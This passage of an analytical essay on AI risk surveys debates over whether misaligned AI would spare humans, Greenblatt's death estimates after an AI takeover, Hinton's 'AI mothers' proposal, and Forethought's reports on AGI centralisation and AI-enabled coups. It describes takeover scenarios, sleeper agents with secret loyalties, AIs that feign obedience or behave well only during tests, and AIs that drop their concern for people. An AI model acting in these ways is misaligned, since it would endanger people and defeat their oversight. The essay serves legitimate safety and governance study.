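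Christiano answers that helpers can ask the creatures what they want. Most people would find out that the creatures don't want to be murdered, and so wouldn't murder them. If the creatures hate the help they are offered, an ordinary kind person tries something else, and doesn't need a theory of what the creatures would want after centuries of reflection.

This is probably the strongest step in Christiano's argument, because the AI would only have to accept when people say no, rather than meet a complicated target. Soares replies that the danger is less obvious than murder, since people might agree to every step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. For example, a teenager with unlimited power could permanently commit to a foolish philosophy, and an AI that respected the teenager's wishes would let it happen.

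The exchange made Soares slightly more open to the idea that a random unaligned AI would warp existing people to its liking instead of killing them. He thought the argument might support a probability of at least one in a thousand for that outcome.

#### Where the disagreement stands

Christiano and Soares now both accept that a mind could easily develop some interest in weaker beings. They still disagree about whether that interest usually includes respect for what those beings say they want, and humans are the only example either of them can cite. Christiano thinks this respect is a natural part of caring about somebody, while Soares thinks it is a human peculiarity that an AI is unlikely to share.

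The behaviour of present AI systems doesn't settle whether a small amount of care would protect people. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against assuming that an AI which acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice. It may have several drives that produce kind behaviour in today's conditions and different behaviour once it can reshape the world. They point out that even conservation-minded humans might edit agonising parasites out of nature if they could. An AI might likewise alter humanity while preserving it, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly all life forms equally and build a paradise for nematode worms.

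They offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, and a long list of bad possibilities doesn't show that the good one is improbable. Human children could also misunderstand "be kind" in many ways, but most don't. The list does show that a small weight on "humans" has to be specified in more detail before it amounts to a small weight on human welfare.

Oliver Habryka doubts that even the right kind of care would last. He compares it to the care people once had for the gods of the sky, which ended when they concluded that there were none. He expects a much more intelligent mind to find the concepts of "existing agents" and "preferences" similarly confused, so an AI would stop being kind to the people who happen to be alive as it thought more clearly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that by this reasoning most humans would also choose human extinction if they reflected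 long enough, which he finds implausible.

Another participant suggested that the simplest version of this kindness is strict non-interference, in which the AI leaves people and their surroundings alone. Such restraint may be easier to achieve than care, because the AI would only need to know what to leave alone and would not have to interpret anyone's wishes. But non-interference alone gives people no protection from the next AI system.

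### What it costs to leave people alive

To protect people, an AI's kindness also has to outweigh whatever the AI gains by harming them. One critic pointed out that humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal welfare but vastly more on producing meat, cheese and eggs. Chickens would be better off if humans neither cared about them nor wanted anything from them.

A simple formula, which is not from the exchange, makes the condition clearer. Suppose that sparing people costs an AI a share c of all the resources it could ever use, and that it values their survival as much as it values a share k for its other goals. It spares them if

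k > c

If c is one billionth, a k of one millionth is easily enough. But if the AI has a particular use for people, or for the land they live on, c rises and the same k may be too small.

A second difficulty is that k may not be a fixed share of the AI's resources. Suppose an AI would give up at most one solar system to keep people alive. While it controls ten solar systems, k is a tenth. Later it expects to reach a billion galaxies, and sparing people would delay it enough to lose one of them. That is only a billionth of the total, but a galaxy has a hundred billion stars, so the AI refuses, even though it cares about people as much as before.

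A commenter made this objection to Greenblatt with an example about fruit. Someone who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. Valuing something slightly therefore doesn't mean giving it a small share.

Greenblatt answered that he means a different attitude, a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, however rich one becomes. Many people have this attitude. He says even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He agrees that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the people who were there first.

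This means mild alignment has to be a fairly exact goal. Developers would have to give AI systems something like a rule that people keep what they need at any level of wealth. If the systems had only a faint liking for people, their other goals could outweigh it and leave people with no protection.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

In 2025 Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power on Earth, about half of the people then alive would die, and the probability of human extinction would be about 25%. He counts as dead anyone whom an AI changes beyond recognition without consent, or copies into a computer against their considered wishes. He describes the work as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and doesn't think moderate disagreements about the figures should change what people do.

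He separates the deaths by cause.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider harm | Would slight care prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs' industrial expansion makes the Earth uninhabitable | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die | Usually |
| AIs actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths | Rarely |
| Killing people helps the AIs take or keep power | 5% | About 25% of people die on average | Rarely |

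The figures in the last row apply only if industrial expansion has not already killed everyone. Together the three causes give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. This adds about 26 percentage points, which brings the expected share of people who die to roughly half.

#### Industrial expansion

For the largest cause, Greenblatt first estimates what AIs would give up by keeping people alive. AIs that wanted to expand as fast as possible might boil the oceans with waste heat. To save people, they would have to pause, gather everyone into shelters and then carry on. He thinks this would probably delay them by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A patient AI that plans to settle other galaxies would lose well under a billionth of everything it could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth itself would use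 more resources than sheltering its inhabitants, but probably also less than a billionth. Keeping people only as digital copies might use a trillionth.

He then puts the chance that the AIs have at least this much motivation at about 85%. He estimates about a 20% chance that such a small motivation fails anyway, for example because it takes the wrong form. That leaves a chance of 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70%, that the AIs have this motivation and it protects people. Greenblatt also sees a 30% chance that the AIs care much more, giving people over a thousandth of their resources, which lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%. Some AIs may also not want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, he arrives at the 25% chance that a large fraction of people die from this cause.

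Kindness accounts for only part of the 85%. Greenblatt thinks that other beings might also pay an AI to keep people alive. These could be aliens it meets in space, or distant beings it never contacts but whose behaviour it can predict well enough to make a kind of bargain with them, which philosophers call acausal trade. He guessed that 60% of his optimism depends on trade and 40% on the AI's own kindness. He puts the chance that an AI would be slightly kind in the necessary sense at 50% or somewhat more.

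Greenblatt's estimates depend heavily on the trading partners. If, without them, the chance that a small motivation exists falls from 85% to 50%, and the failure rate stays at 15%, the chance that the motivation exists and works is only about 43%. The danger from industrial expansion is then 57%, twice the 28% calculated with trade. Readers who find trade with unseen aliens implausible should therefore be much more pessimistic than Greenblatt, even if they share all his views about kindness.

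#### Deaths during the fight for power

A small amount of care does very little about the other two causes. An AI that would spend a billionth of its resources on people won't accept a 1% lower chance of victory for their sake. Only an AI that cared a great deal about them would do that.

Several readers thought Greenblatt had underestimated this danger. They argued that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would face the risk of people launching missiles or building a competitor, and that releasing a deadly virus would simplify its plans. Greenblatt had compared AI takeovers with human coups, which usually kill a small part of the population. The critics objected that coup leaders want subjects to rule, while AIs don't need any. He replied that rulers of mineral-rich countries also need few of their citizens, yet coups there are often not very bloody. Killing people early could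 also provoke a stronger response, and an AI that quietly gathers power may never need to kill them.

Another reader suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war by faking launch orders. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

He also remarks that mass deaths become more likely as the number of rogue AIs increases, since it takes only one that benefits from a pandemic. This point is more important for a world of many AI systems. The same applies to industry. If several AIs share power and some want to expand at any cost to the Earth, they will do so unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them.

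The case for a trillionth doesn't account for an attack by another system. Suppose that nine of ten equally powerful systems each set aside a trillionth of their resources for people. That is enough to feed everybody, but it provides almost no defence against the tenth system, which can attack with all it has. The nine may still stop it for other reasons, perhaps because they also depend on the Earth or don't want a violent neighbour. If they have no such reason, they care too little about people to fight for them. A guardian therefore needs to value people enough to fight a war for them, because mild care is enough only in peacetime.

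### Raemon's argument from selection

In October 2025 Raemon, who writes online about AI risk, argued that most biological humans would probably die out within 10 to 80 years even if the arrival of superintelligence went fairly well, though Raemon considers the upper end of that range very unrealistic. Raemon counts people as dying out if they give up their humanity faster than they would like in order to keep up, or if they move into computers under circumstances that make their consent doubtful.

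Raemon grants several optimistic assumptions for the sake of argument:

- AI develops gradually and in many places, because a worldwide halt or a single controlled project is politically impossible.
- Superintelligent systems are fairly likely to be somewhat nice.
- Researchers can run many informative experiments on AI systems of nearly human ability.
- Defensive systems detect and stop AIs that try to improve themselves explosively and take over.
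- Nobody fully solves alignment before groups of powerful, partly aligned AIs dominate the solar system.

The next step in the argument is that digital minds are easy to copy and modify, so there will be many lineages, and at least one will try to seize as many resources as it can. Its descendants will inherit that tendency. There is enough for everybody at first, but eventually the AIs use up or claim everything in the solar system, and the greedier lineages own more of it than the others. Without an authority to restrain them, AIs that exploit the Earth gain an advantage over those that leave it alone.

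Superintelligent minds would also evolve quickly. In one calendar year, they might go through hundreds or thousands of years of experience and many generations of copies.

Raemon illustrates the pressure with the computer game *Factorio*, in which a stranded traveller has to build an industrial economy on an inhabited planet to get home. Raemon tried to avoid harming the native creatures, and gave up a convenient oil field because they lived on it. But pollution from the mines provoked them to attack, and destroying a small nearby colony began to look almost merciful. Raemon didn't destroy it, but better understood afterwards how decent people could run an empire. The history of real empires is stronger evidence than a game for how people with ordinary human values have treated weaker neighbours.

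#### How much selection a small kindness would face

Greenblatt had already answered an argument similar to Raemon's. An AI that cares about people can see that it needs power to help them later, so it can compete as hard as anyone else now and be kind once its position is secure. Caring a little about people therefore puts it at very little disadvantage.

A calculation supports this. Suppose two lineages are identical except that one gives a share s of its resources to people and therefore grows more slowly. While the indifferent lineage grows by a factor of G, the caring one grows by a factor of G^(1 − s). If G is 10³⁰, a lineage that gives away 10% ends up a thousandth as large as the indifferent one, and a lineage that gives away 1% ends up about half as large. A lineage that gives away a billionth ends up smaller by less than one part in ten million.

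Competition would therefore eliminate generous care long before it eliminated mild care. This is an advantage for mild alignment, but also a reason to doubt that competing AI systems will keep giving people a large share.

The calculation omits other ways AI systems could lose a small amount of care, such as copying errors. If one copy in a thousand loses its concern for people in each generation, 37% of a lineage still has it after a thousand generations, but only 0.7% after five thousand. Selection wouldn't repair the loss, because caring brings no advantage. The AIs would have to check their successors carefully, which they might do if they cared enough.

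Protecting people may also come to require more resources. Greenblatt concedes that in an all-out race the AIs could heat the planet so much that people need huge shelters, and an AI willing to give people only a millionth or a billionth of its resources might not be able to provide them. He expects the AIs to reach some agreement before that happens. Even if every other AI lineage would have given people a trillionth of its resources, they gain nothing from this if a single greedy lineage takes the Earth.

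#### Replies to Raemon

The most direct reply is that superintelligent minds would see the danger and agree to prevent it. Raemon accepts that this would solve the problem, but only if the AIs that still cared about something worthwhile were strong enough to enforce the agreement. If they waited a year, they might already be too weak. Such a coalition would be a collective guardian, a version of Bostrom's singleton made of many agents.

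One reader pointed out that if somebody could defend a region of space against any attacker, people might survive and keep their home, though they would lose the rest of the universe. The reader doubted that such a defence is possible.

Another reader distrusted planning so far ahead. They argued that someone who saw an early steam engine in 1712 might have foreseen trains, but not nuclear weapons or the internet, and would probably have done harm by trying to design a permanently good industrial future. The reader also feared that whoever holds power today would control any authority strong enough to stop evolution. Raemon agreed that people can't plan such a transition in detail, but thought they could at least rule out some approaches that are bound to fail.

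A more optimistic critic said that people who expect to muddle through usually think AI systems will turn out to be aligned, rather than just slightly nice, even though developers may never prove it. Raemon's argument doesn't address this position, since it starts with systems that are only partly aligned.

Some readers thought the argument was too mild. One said that people could be harmed even without evolution, because the owners of the most powerful AI systems could treat everyone else as empires treated their colonies. In that case, raising AI systems to an average human level of morality would not be enough to protect people.

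Raemon is only moderately confident, and the range of 10 to 80 years is a guess. The weakest assumption is probably that no authority emerges to keep order. States already prevent most people from taking their neighbours' land, although some would like to, and AI systems that had kept order through the whole transition might continue to do so. But people's long-term safety would then depend on whoever keeps order, and a small amount of care in the other systems can't replace that authority.

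### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his early work on neural networks, wants much more care from AI systems than a trillionth. At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, he said that intelligent AI systems would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. Fortune (2025) reports that he concluded people should try to make AI care about them instead of trying to dominate it. He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, which is a baby controlling its mother.

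It is unclear from his wording whether he wants one such AI or many. In the One Decision podcast *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, he speaks of the need to develop "a super intelligent AI that is benevolent", which sounds like a single guardian. But at Ai4 he used the plural, saying of these AI mothers that "most of them won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct", according to ABC 17 News.

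"Most" implies that some will lose it. Hinton later said in an interview with Zhao (2025) that controlling a rogue AI mother would take other AI mothers, because human oversight would not be enough. He repeated the point at a conference in Toronto in 2026, saying "It's only those AIs that are going to protect us from rogue AIs," according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*.

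Hinton therefore means a population of protectors, and doesn't require every member to be good. He told the Toronto audience that AIs must care more about people than about themselves. This is the strong devotion that a single guardian would need, rather than mild alignment, but he wants it in many systems at once. If this worked, the AIs would fight for people as a devoted mother would fight for her child, which Christiano's trillionth doesn't provide for. People also wouldn't depend on one machine. But developers would have to succeed at the harder kind of alignment many times.

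#### Would an AI keep its maternal instinct?

An AI that can rewrite its own code could delete its concern for people, but Hinton thinks it wouldn't want to. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that, at the Starmus festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he compared such an AI to a mother whose baby is crying at night. She may wish she could sleep, but she wouldn't give up the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer.

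The reasoning is sound for deliberate changes by an AI that understands its own motives, and it applies to mild care as well. In the formula above, an AI that deletes its concern for people saves c and, judged by the values it has before the change, loses k. It keeps the concern if k is greater than c, which is also the condition for sparing people. The argument doesn't cover copying errors, retraining by somebody else, or a new interpretation of what caring means. It also doesn't show how to give an AI the instinct.

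#### The main criticisms

The most serious objection is that there is no known method for making AI systems care about people. Hinton conceded at Ai4 that it wasn't clear to him how to do this technically, but said researchers had to work on it. More than a year later, IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) still described the proposal as theoretical and noted that nobody had a reliable way to make future superintelligent systems put human safety first.

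Hinton himself has given a reason why success would be hard to confirm. At Starmus he described a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that rigged its emissions tests, in which an AI that recognises a test could behave well only until the test ends. A developer might then mistake an AI that knows how mothers behave for one that cares as a mother does.

Other critics dislike the maternal metaphor. TechCentral.ie calls it sexist, though not necessarily in intent, and objects to the hidden assumption that care is feminine. The technical proposal could stay the same under another name, because Hinton mainly needs an example of a strong party that reliably serves a weak one, and a devoted father or nurse would also fit.

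An AI that cared for people as a parent does might also make their decisions for them, whatever the relationship was called. Parents decide what their babies eat and where they live, but they expect them to grow up. One of Hinton's slides in Toronto referred to helping people "realize their full but rather limited potential", which suggests that humanity would remain dependent. A reader of Raemon's essay made the same point about a beloved family dog, which nobody consults about moving house or being neutered. Soares's worry about the wrong kind of care is no smaller when the care is strong. An AI that was passionately kind but mistaken about what was good for people would use all its power to impose its idea on them, whereas a slightly kind one might neglect them.

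Hinton hopes that governments could cooperate on making AI care about people even while they compete in other ways. GZERO Media (2025) says this may be one of the few areas where they could work together. They plausibly have an incentive to, because no government wants an AI to replace it, and a method that worked in one country's systems would protect the others too. But a government might be less willing to accept an AI that put the welfare of humanity above that government's orders.

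Hinton would say this is the purpose of the idea. According to TechCentral.ie, he prefers the mother to the assistant as a model because people can dismiss an assistant but not their own mother. He sees this as an advantage, since an AI that people could dismiss would have a motive to escape their control. But people could not dismiss a bad AI mother either, and would have to hope that the others were willing and able to step in.

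## One AGI project or several: fewer failures against concentrated power

Governments can influence whether people end up with one very powerful AI system or many by deciding how many organisations may build AGI. The US government, for example, could merge the leading companies' projects or shut down all but one. This would leave fewer systems to worry about and make a single guardian more likely. But whoever ran the remaining project would have far more power than any AI company has today.

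Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this choice in detail. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very advanced AI. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the paper, call AI development centralised if only one project does pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model. Several companies working under strict government licences would still count as several projects. They use "Western" mostly to mean American, because they expect no serious AGI developers outside the United States and China in the near future.

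### Racing, theft and power

Davidson and Hadshar compare one project with several on three variables: racing, information security and the concentration of power.

Developers who are racing have less time for safety work and are less likely to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when a pause would be most valuable. A single Western project would end the race between Western developers. But this may help less than it seems, because regulators could also slow down several companies, and teams within one project can race each other. Competition also has safety benefits, since it gives companies a reason to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research so that they look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

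Merging the American AGI projects into one could either lengthen or shorten their lead over China. Suppose that several American projects would need 24 months to reach AGI and that China would need 30 (these figures are invented). If a merger pools enough computing power to save the Americans 6 months, their lead doubles to 12 months, which gives them time for a longer pause. But if China responds with its own merger and saves 9 months, the lead shrinks to 3. A large government project might also be slow and bureaucratic, and it would be hard to pause if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China.

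One commenter thought the best thing about a single project would be its slowness. They compared it to fusion research, where they thought progress became very slow once most of the funding went to one type of reactor. One author replied that they didn't want a delay that also made people worse at their work, since reducing the risks from AI would take a lot of competence.

On security, a single project has fewer systems to defend, more money to spend and better access to the government's best protection. It is also a more tempting target, so foreign spies might attack it sooner and with more effort. And it might not be smaller than the separate projects combined. Hadshar gives the example of a government merging three laboratories of 100 employees each and expanding them into a project of 1,000.

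Aaron Scher, who writes about AI governance, illustrated the case for a single project with made-up numbers. If thieves have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model, and a 33% chance against each of three separate projects because they have to divide their efforts, they have a 70% chance of stealing at least one of the three. To match the single project, each of the three would have to hold the thieves' chance to about 21%. Hadshar thinks this may be achievable. She expected that the US government could protect two to five projects at or near the top of the usual five-level security scale, and she argued that making every project secure enough matters more than whether a single project would be even more secure.

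The effect on power is easier to predict. Without competitors, a single project would have more resources than any of the projects it replaced, and fewer outside experts could recognise and expose misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best products cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would probably work more closely with the government, because a President can give one project more attention than each of five. The company and the government would then become more like a single organisation, when they might otherwise have checked each other.

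#### A tentative verdict

Davidson and Hadshar say it is very unclear whether centralising AGI development would be good or bad, and that nobody should be very confident it would be good. Their best guess is that it would be bad on balance, because it concentrates power too much and probably wouldn't make an AI takeover much less likely. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than whether there is one project or several. Good versions of both would depend on the US government doing its job well.

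Their verdict depends partly on their estimate that misaligned AI has a less than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is lower than many other researchers' estimates. Suppose centralising cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but added 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes were equally bad. Someone who put the takeover risk at 8% would expect centralising to reduce it by only 1.6 points, less than the 3 points added to the risk of dictatorship, and so should oppose it. Someone who put the takeover risk at 50% would expect a 10-point reduction and should support centralising. However, Hadshar doubts that a high estimate settles the matter, because a fiercer race with China could make a takeover more likely.

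### Each project as a draw from an urn

Scher thought the note had missed an important argument. He compared building an AGI to drawing from an urn of aligned and misaligned AIs. Every additional project means more draws, and he thinks a misaligned AGI does more harm than an aligned one does good. If each draw has a 5% chance of being misaligned, the figure he uses as an example, the chance of at least one misaligned AGI is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six.

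Racing makes this worse, because developers who cut corners put more bad balls in the urn and draw more often. But Scher's argument applies even if nobody is racing. He wants a single, tightly controlled process in which people inspect every ball before drawing another. They would use any aligned AIs they found for alignment research, which would improve the contents of the urn, and draw again only when they were confident of the result.

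Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. She didn't think it was obvious that going from one project to two or three was harmful. She was more worried about a misaligned AI with no rivals than about misaligned systems alongside powerful aligned ones.

Davidson went further. He summed up Scher's view as the belief that one bad apple spoils the bunch, and answered that it was also plausible that "one good apple saves the bunch". In his view, a single responsible company could change the situation for everyone if it did any of three things:

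- find a method of alignment that works for more capable systems, and share it
- produce convincing experimental evidence that ordinary training leads to misaligned AIs that seek power
- show that a company can follow strict safety practices and still make money.

Scher estimated the chances that these would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe, if they happened, at 75%, 30% and 20% respectively. But he doubted that a company would give its competitors something as valuable as a working alignment method. He also asked what the experimental evidence would lead to, and said he would call it centralisation if the government used that evidence to stop other companies from building more capable models.

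Davidson didn't accept this use of the word, because he was worried about one organisation having sole control of an extremely powerful technology, and a regulator that restrains five companies doesn't give any organisation that control. He also pointed out that an aligned AGI could help people test whether other AIs were aligned. He guessed that people would be better off with five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than with a single project that had a two-in-five chance of solving it.

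Scher and Davidson are debating the choice between a guardian and mild alignment in different words. Scher applies a weakest-link rule to AI projects, and Davidson applies a best-shot rule. However, Davidson's good project saves the others by giving them evidence and methods, so it doesn't have to overpower anybody. This is possible as long as the reckless projects can't yet do irreversible damage and their managers or regulators can still change course.

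This probably explains why Davidson expected the answer to change. He thought one good project would make the larger difference with 2024 capabilities and for the next few years. Once AI was superhuman, he wrote, this could easily reverse, because an AI might be able to design weapons that could destroy the world. A good example doesn't stop a weapon that somebody has already released, so the good project would need to be strong enough to stop the bad one.

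### The assumption that decides between them

A simple calculation, which is not from the exchange, shows what the two sides would have to settle. Let p be the chance that a project produces an aligned AGI, and let h be the chance that an aligned AGI protects people when another project has produced a misaligned one. With a single project, people are safe with a probability of p. With two independent projects, they are safe if both succeed, or if one succeeds and manages to hold off the other:

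p² + 2p(1 − p)h

For any p between 0 and 1 (exclusive), this is larger than p if h is more than one half and smaller if h is less than one half. So two people can disagree completely about how hard alignment is and still agree about whether a second project would help, as long as they agree on whether a defender usually beats an attacker with similar resources.

Scher is confident that the defender usually loses. He says that if one actor tried to destroy humanity and another with equal resources tried to protect it, the attacker would succeed. He argues that human bodies are fragile and that an AI could control key people by threatening their families. Assassins have killed 8% of US presidents, who are among the best-protected people in the world, and he thinks engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons also favour the attacker. He accepts that killing everyone with current technology would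 be hard, but doesn't think an AI would need to do that to take power.

In a comment elsewhere, Scher adds that superintelligent AIs might produce a century's worth of new technology in five years, and that the defenders would have to cope with every lethal invention in time. If there were twenty such inventions, and the defenders had an independent 97% chance of coping with each, they would have a 54% chance of coping with all twenty. So a defence that works very well against each weapon could be only just good enough to justify a second project.

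With more projects, the threshold depends on p. In Davidson's example, where exactly two projects out of five have solved alignment, five projects are better than one if h is above 40%. If each of the five instead has an independent 95% chance of success, h has to be above about 78%. That threshold is easier to meet than it sounds, because when any project fails, usually only one does, leaving four aligned AGIs against one misaligned one. If all the projects use the same method, and it works for all of them or none, adding projects doesn't change the chance of a good outcome.

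Scher agrees that some defences would work, such as destroying advanced computing hardware, controlling who may use it, or a global treaty that bans advanced AI. He sees these as forms of centralised control. But a regulator that can quickly find and stop a bad project raises h without giving one developer a monopoly, so his argument supports strong control over AI projects more clearly than it supports having only one, though it also supports limiting their number. A later commenter on Davidson's side preferred two projects to one, but also two to six.

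### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Scher's urn leaves out what the people in charge might do with an aligned AGI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) covers this danger, defining an AI-enabled coup as a small group, or even one person, using advanced AI to take over a country. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. The report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

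Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. An AI workforce loyal only to its leader could remove this limit. This might happen without anyone plotting to seize power. During a military crisis, a president could insist that robot soldiers obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers might train them to follow both the law and the president without specifying which comes first. In some situations the robots would then carry out an illegal order.

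Copies of one AI are also much less likely than people to refuse independently of each other. As an invented example, suppose a coup needs 1,000 officers and fails if 50 of them refuse. If each officer has an independent 10% chance of refusing, about 100 will refuse, and the coup will almost certainly fail. If 1,000 copies of the same AI replace the officers, and that AI has a 10% chance of refusing, either all the copies refuse or none do, so the coup succeeds 90% of the time. A plotter might not need to automate the whole army, because real coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

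If nobody would accept an openly loyal AI, a plotter could build one whose loyalty is secret. Once AIs do most AI development, a chief executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until some of them ended up in military equipment. Researchers have already trained simple "sleeper agents", AIs that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. The report describes hiding such a loyalty in a prominent AI system as very difficult in 2025, because it took a lot of technical work and was easy to discover. It predicts that this will become easier as AIs replace the employees who might notice.

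A small group could also gain exclusive access to the most powerful AI systems. By the report's rough calculation, an AI project might be able to run between one and ten billion copies of an AI with roughly human abilities by 2030, each working about five times as many hours as a person. A leader with sole access to them could design weapons in secret, hack into military robots, or plan an election campaign and a legal strategy that nobody else could match. The leader might cite secrecy or safety as a respectable reason to keep everyone else out.

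These dangers reinforce one another. AIs that openly obey a chief executive can insert secret loyalties into later systems, and someone with exclusive access to the best AI can hide those loyalties too well for auditors to find. In the report's fictional scenario, the United States puts all its AGI research into one project. The project's head gradually replaces his researchers with AIs that answer to him, and starts to worry about what the Pentagon will do with his work. He has secret loyalties built into every new system, and later uses the army's robots to surround the White House.

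A single project makes such a story more plausible. Outside auditors would lack comparable AI to check the project's work, and the army would have no independent systems to monitor the ones the project supplied. A secret loyalty or a software flaw could then affect every military system at once. The report concedes that having several projects would not remove the danger, but still recommends avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

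### A guardian that obeys a few people and one that obeys nobody

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compare an AI takeover with a coup in *AI-enabled coups*, a post introducing the report. In both cases, people develop a superhuman AI that seizes power. In a takeover, the AI is misaligned and keeps the power for itself, while in a coup it seizes power for the small group that controls it. They consider the two risks similarly important but think coups get much less attention.

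The comparison shows why a guardian AI is dangerous even if its developers solve the technical problem of making it do what they want. The table extends the comparison to guardians, on the assumption that the guardian is too strong for anyone to stop.

| | Guardian that obeys a few people | Guardian that obeys nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | The people in command use it to seize or keep power | It has bad goals, or misunderstands good ones |
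| If it does exactly what its developers intended | It is a more reliable weapon for whoever commands it | People are safe only if the developers chose its goals well |
| Who can correct a mistake | The people in command, if they want to | Nobody |
| If somebody steals the means of control | The thief commands the guardian | There is nothing to steal once it is running |

A guardian meant to obey a few people can also pose the same danger as an independent one. It might only pretend to obey, help its masters take over and then remove them. According to the report, a coup with such an AI could well succeed for a while.

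The earlier calculation of how dangerous a guardian can be and still be worth having used one number, m, for both the risk that it turns on people and the risk that somebody uses it to seize power. Suppose developers make a guardian more obedient, which lowers the chance that it turns on people from 10% to 2% but creates a 10% chance that somebody uses it to seize power. Then m rises to about 12%, just above the 11% limit in one of the earlier examples, so the more obedient guardian would no longer be worth having.

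This treats a human dictatorship and an AI takeover as equally bad. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant considered the view that a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. On that view, a safeguard that made a coup 5 percentage points less likely but an AI takeover 1 point more likely would do twice as much harm as good. The participant pointed out that some safeguards reduce both risks. For example, a government that wants to prevent coups might insist on more audits for hidden goals, which could also find a misaligned AI.

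### Remedies for concentrated power

#### Market access and internal checks

Davidson and Hadshar suggest that a centralised project could do only the pre-training and safety testing. It would share models almost as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The law could also forbid the project to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in media companies, and require it to disclose its capabilities and risks.

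Davidson and Hadshar themselves object that such rules would last only as long as the project or the government wanted them to. A company with competitors has to sell good products to survive, but a monopoly does so under a policy that somebody can reverse. They had seen no plan that would reliably stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it became extremely powerful.

*AI-Enabled Coups* gives some reasons to establish checks anyway. Many people in powerful positions would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, which a safeguard can prevent. Removing an established safeguard would also alert people who would be worse off without it, and they could resist. These reasons are more convincing for the early stages of a project than for a guardian that can already defeat everyone who might resist.

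To prevent one company from pulling too far ahead, Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring the leader to sell models to its competitors, trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. But a guardian has to be much stronger than its rivals, especially where attack is easier than defence, so sharing enough capability to prevent a coup could also leave it too weak to protect people.

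Forethought partly avoids this conflict by treating each kind of capability separately. It would widely share skill in strategy and general intellectual work. It would give powerful hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems, under supervision, and divide military research among several government bodies that can watch one another. A plot would then need more people, and terrorists still wouldn't get the weapons. By the same reasoning, several independent institutions should have to approve a guardian's most dangerous actions. But requiring more approvals may slow its response to an attack.

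#### An international project

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill goes further and describes a project that several democracies would own together. He models it on Intelsat, the organisation that countries created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. A temporary monopoly on AGI would let the project slow down at dangerous moments, and no single country would control superintelligence. He expects a coalition to be less likely than one country to turn into a dictatorship, because each member would fear the others and insist on checks.

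The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would need the project's permission to train any model using more than a set amount of computing power. Non-members that followed the rules would still receive some of the profits.

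Votes depend on ownership, which the draft treaty divides as follows:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries that keep to the rules | 10% |
| For sale to later members and companies | 23% |

The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone, and nobody could make any decision without it. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI, when to release a model and what limits to place on its goals, need two-thirds of the votes. Those limits should prevent the model from being loyal to any one country or person. The United States and all eight other founders would together have 67% of the votes, which is barely enough.

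The draft has some gaps that matter for preventing a coup. Its list of major decisions doesn't include who may use a powerful model inside the project before its release, so the United States might be able to decide this alone. Also, companies that buy shares get no votes, so if they bought almost all of the 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the American share of the vote would rise to about two-thirds. MacAskill's summary of the plan guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty leaves out that requirement.

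The plan would also put half the computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding member access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the trained model and divide it among the members, so that no member could run a stolen copy by itself. This protects a stored model better than one in use, because a data centre needs the working model to run it, and half the hardware would still be in the United States.

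Shared switches would make a coup harder, but they would also make the guardian easier to disable. If each of the nine members had a 1% chance a year of using its switch by mistake or losing control of it, the chance of an unwanted shutdown would be almost 9% a year. Requiring three members to act together would make accidents much rarer. But a plotter could then keep the guardian running by winning over or threatening seven members.

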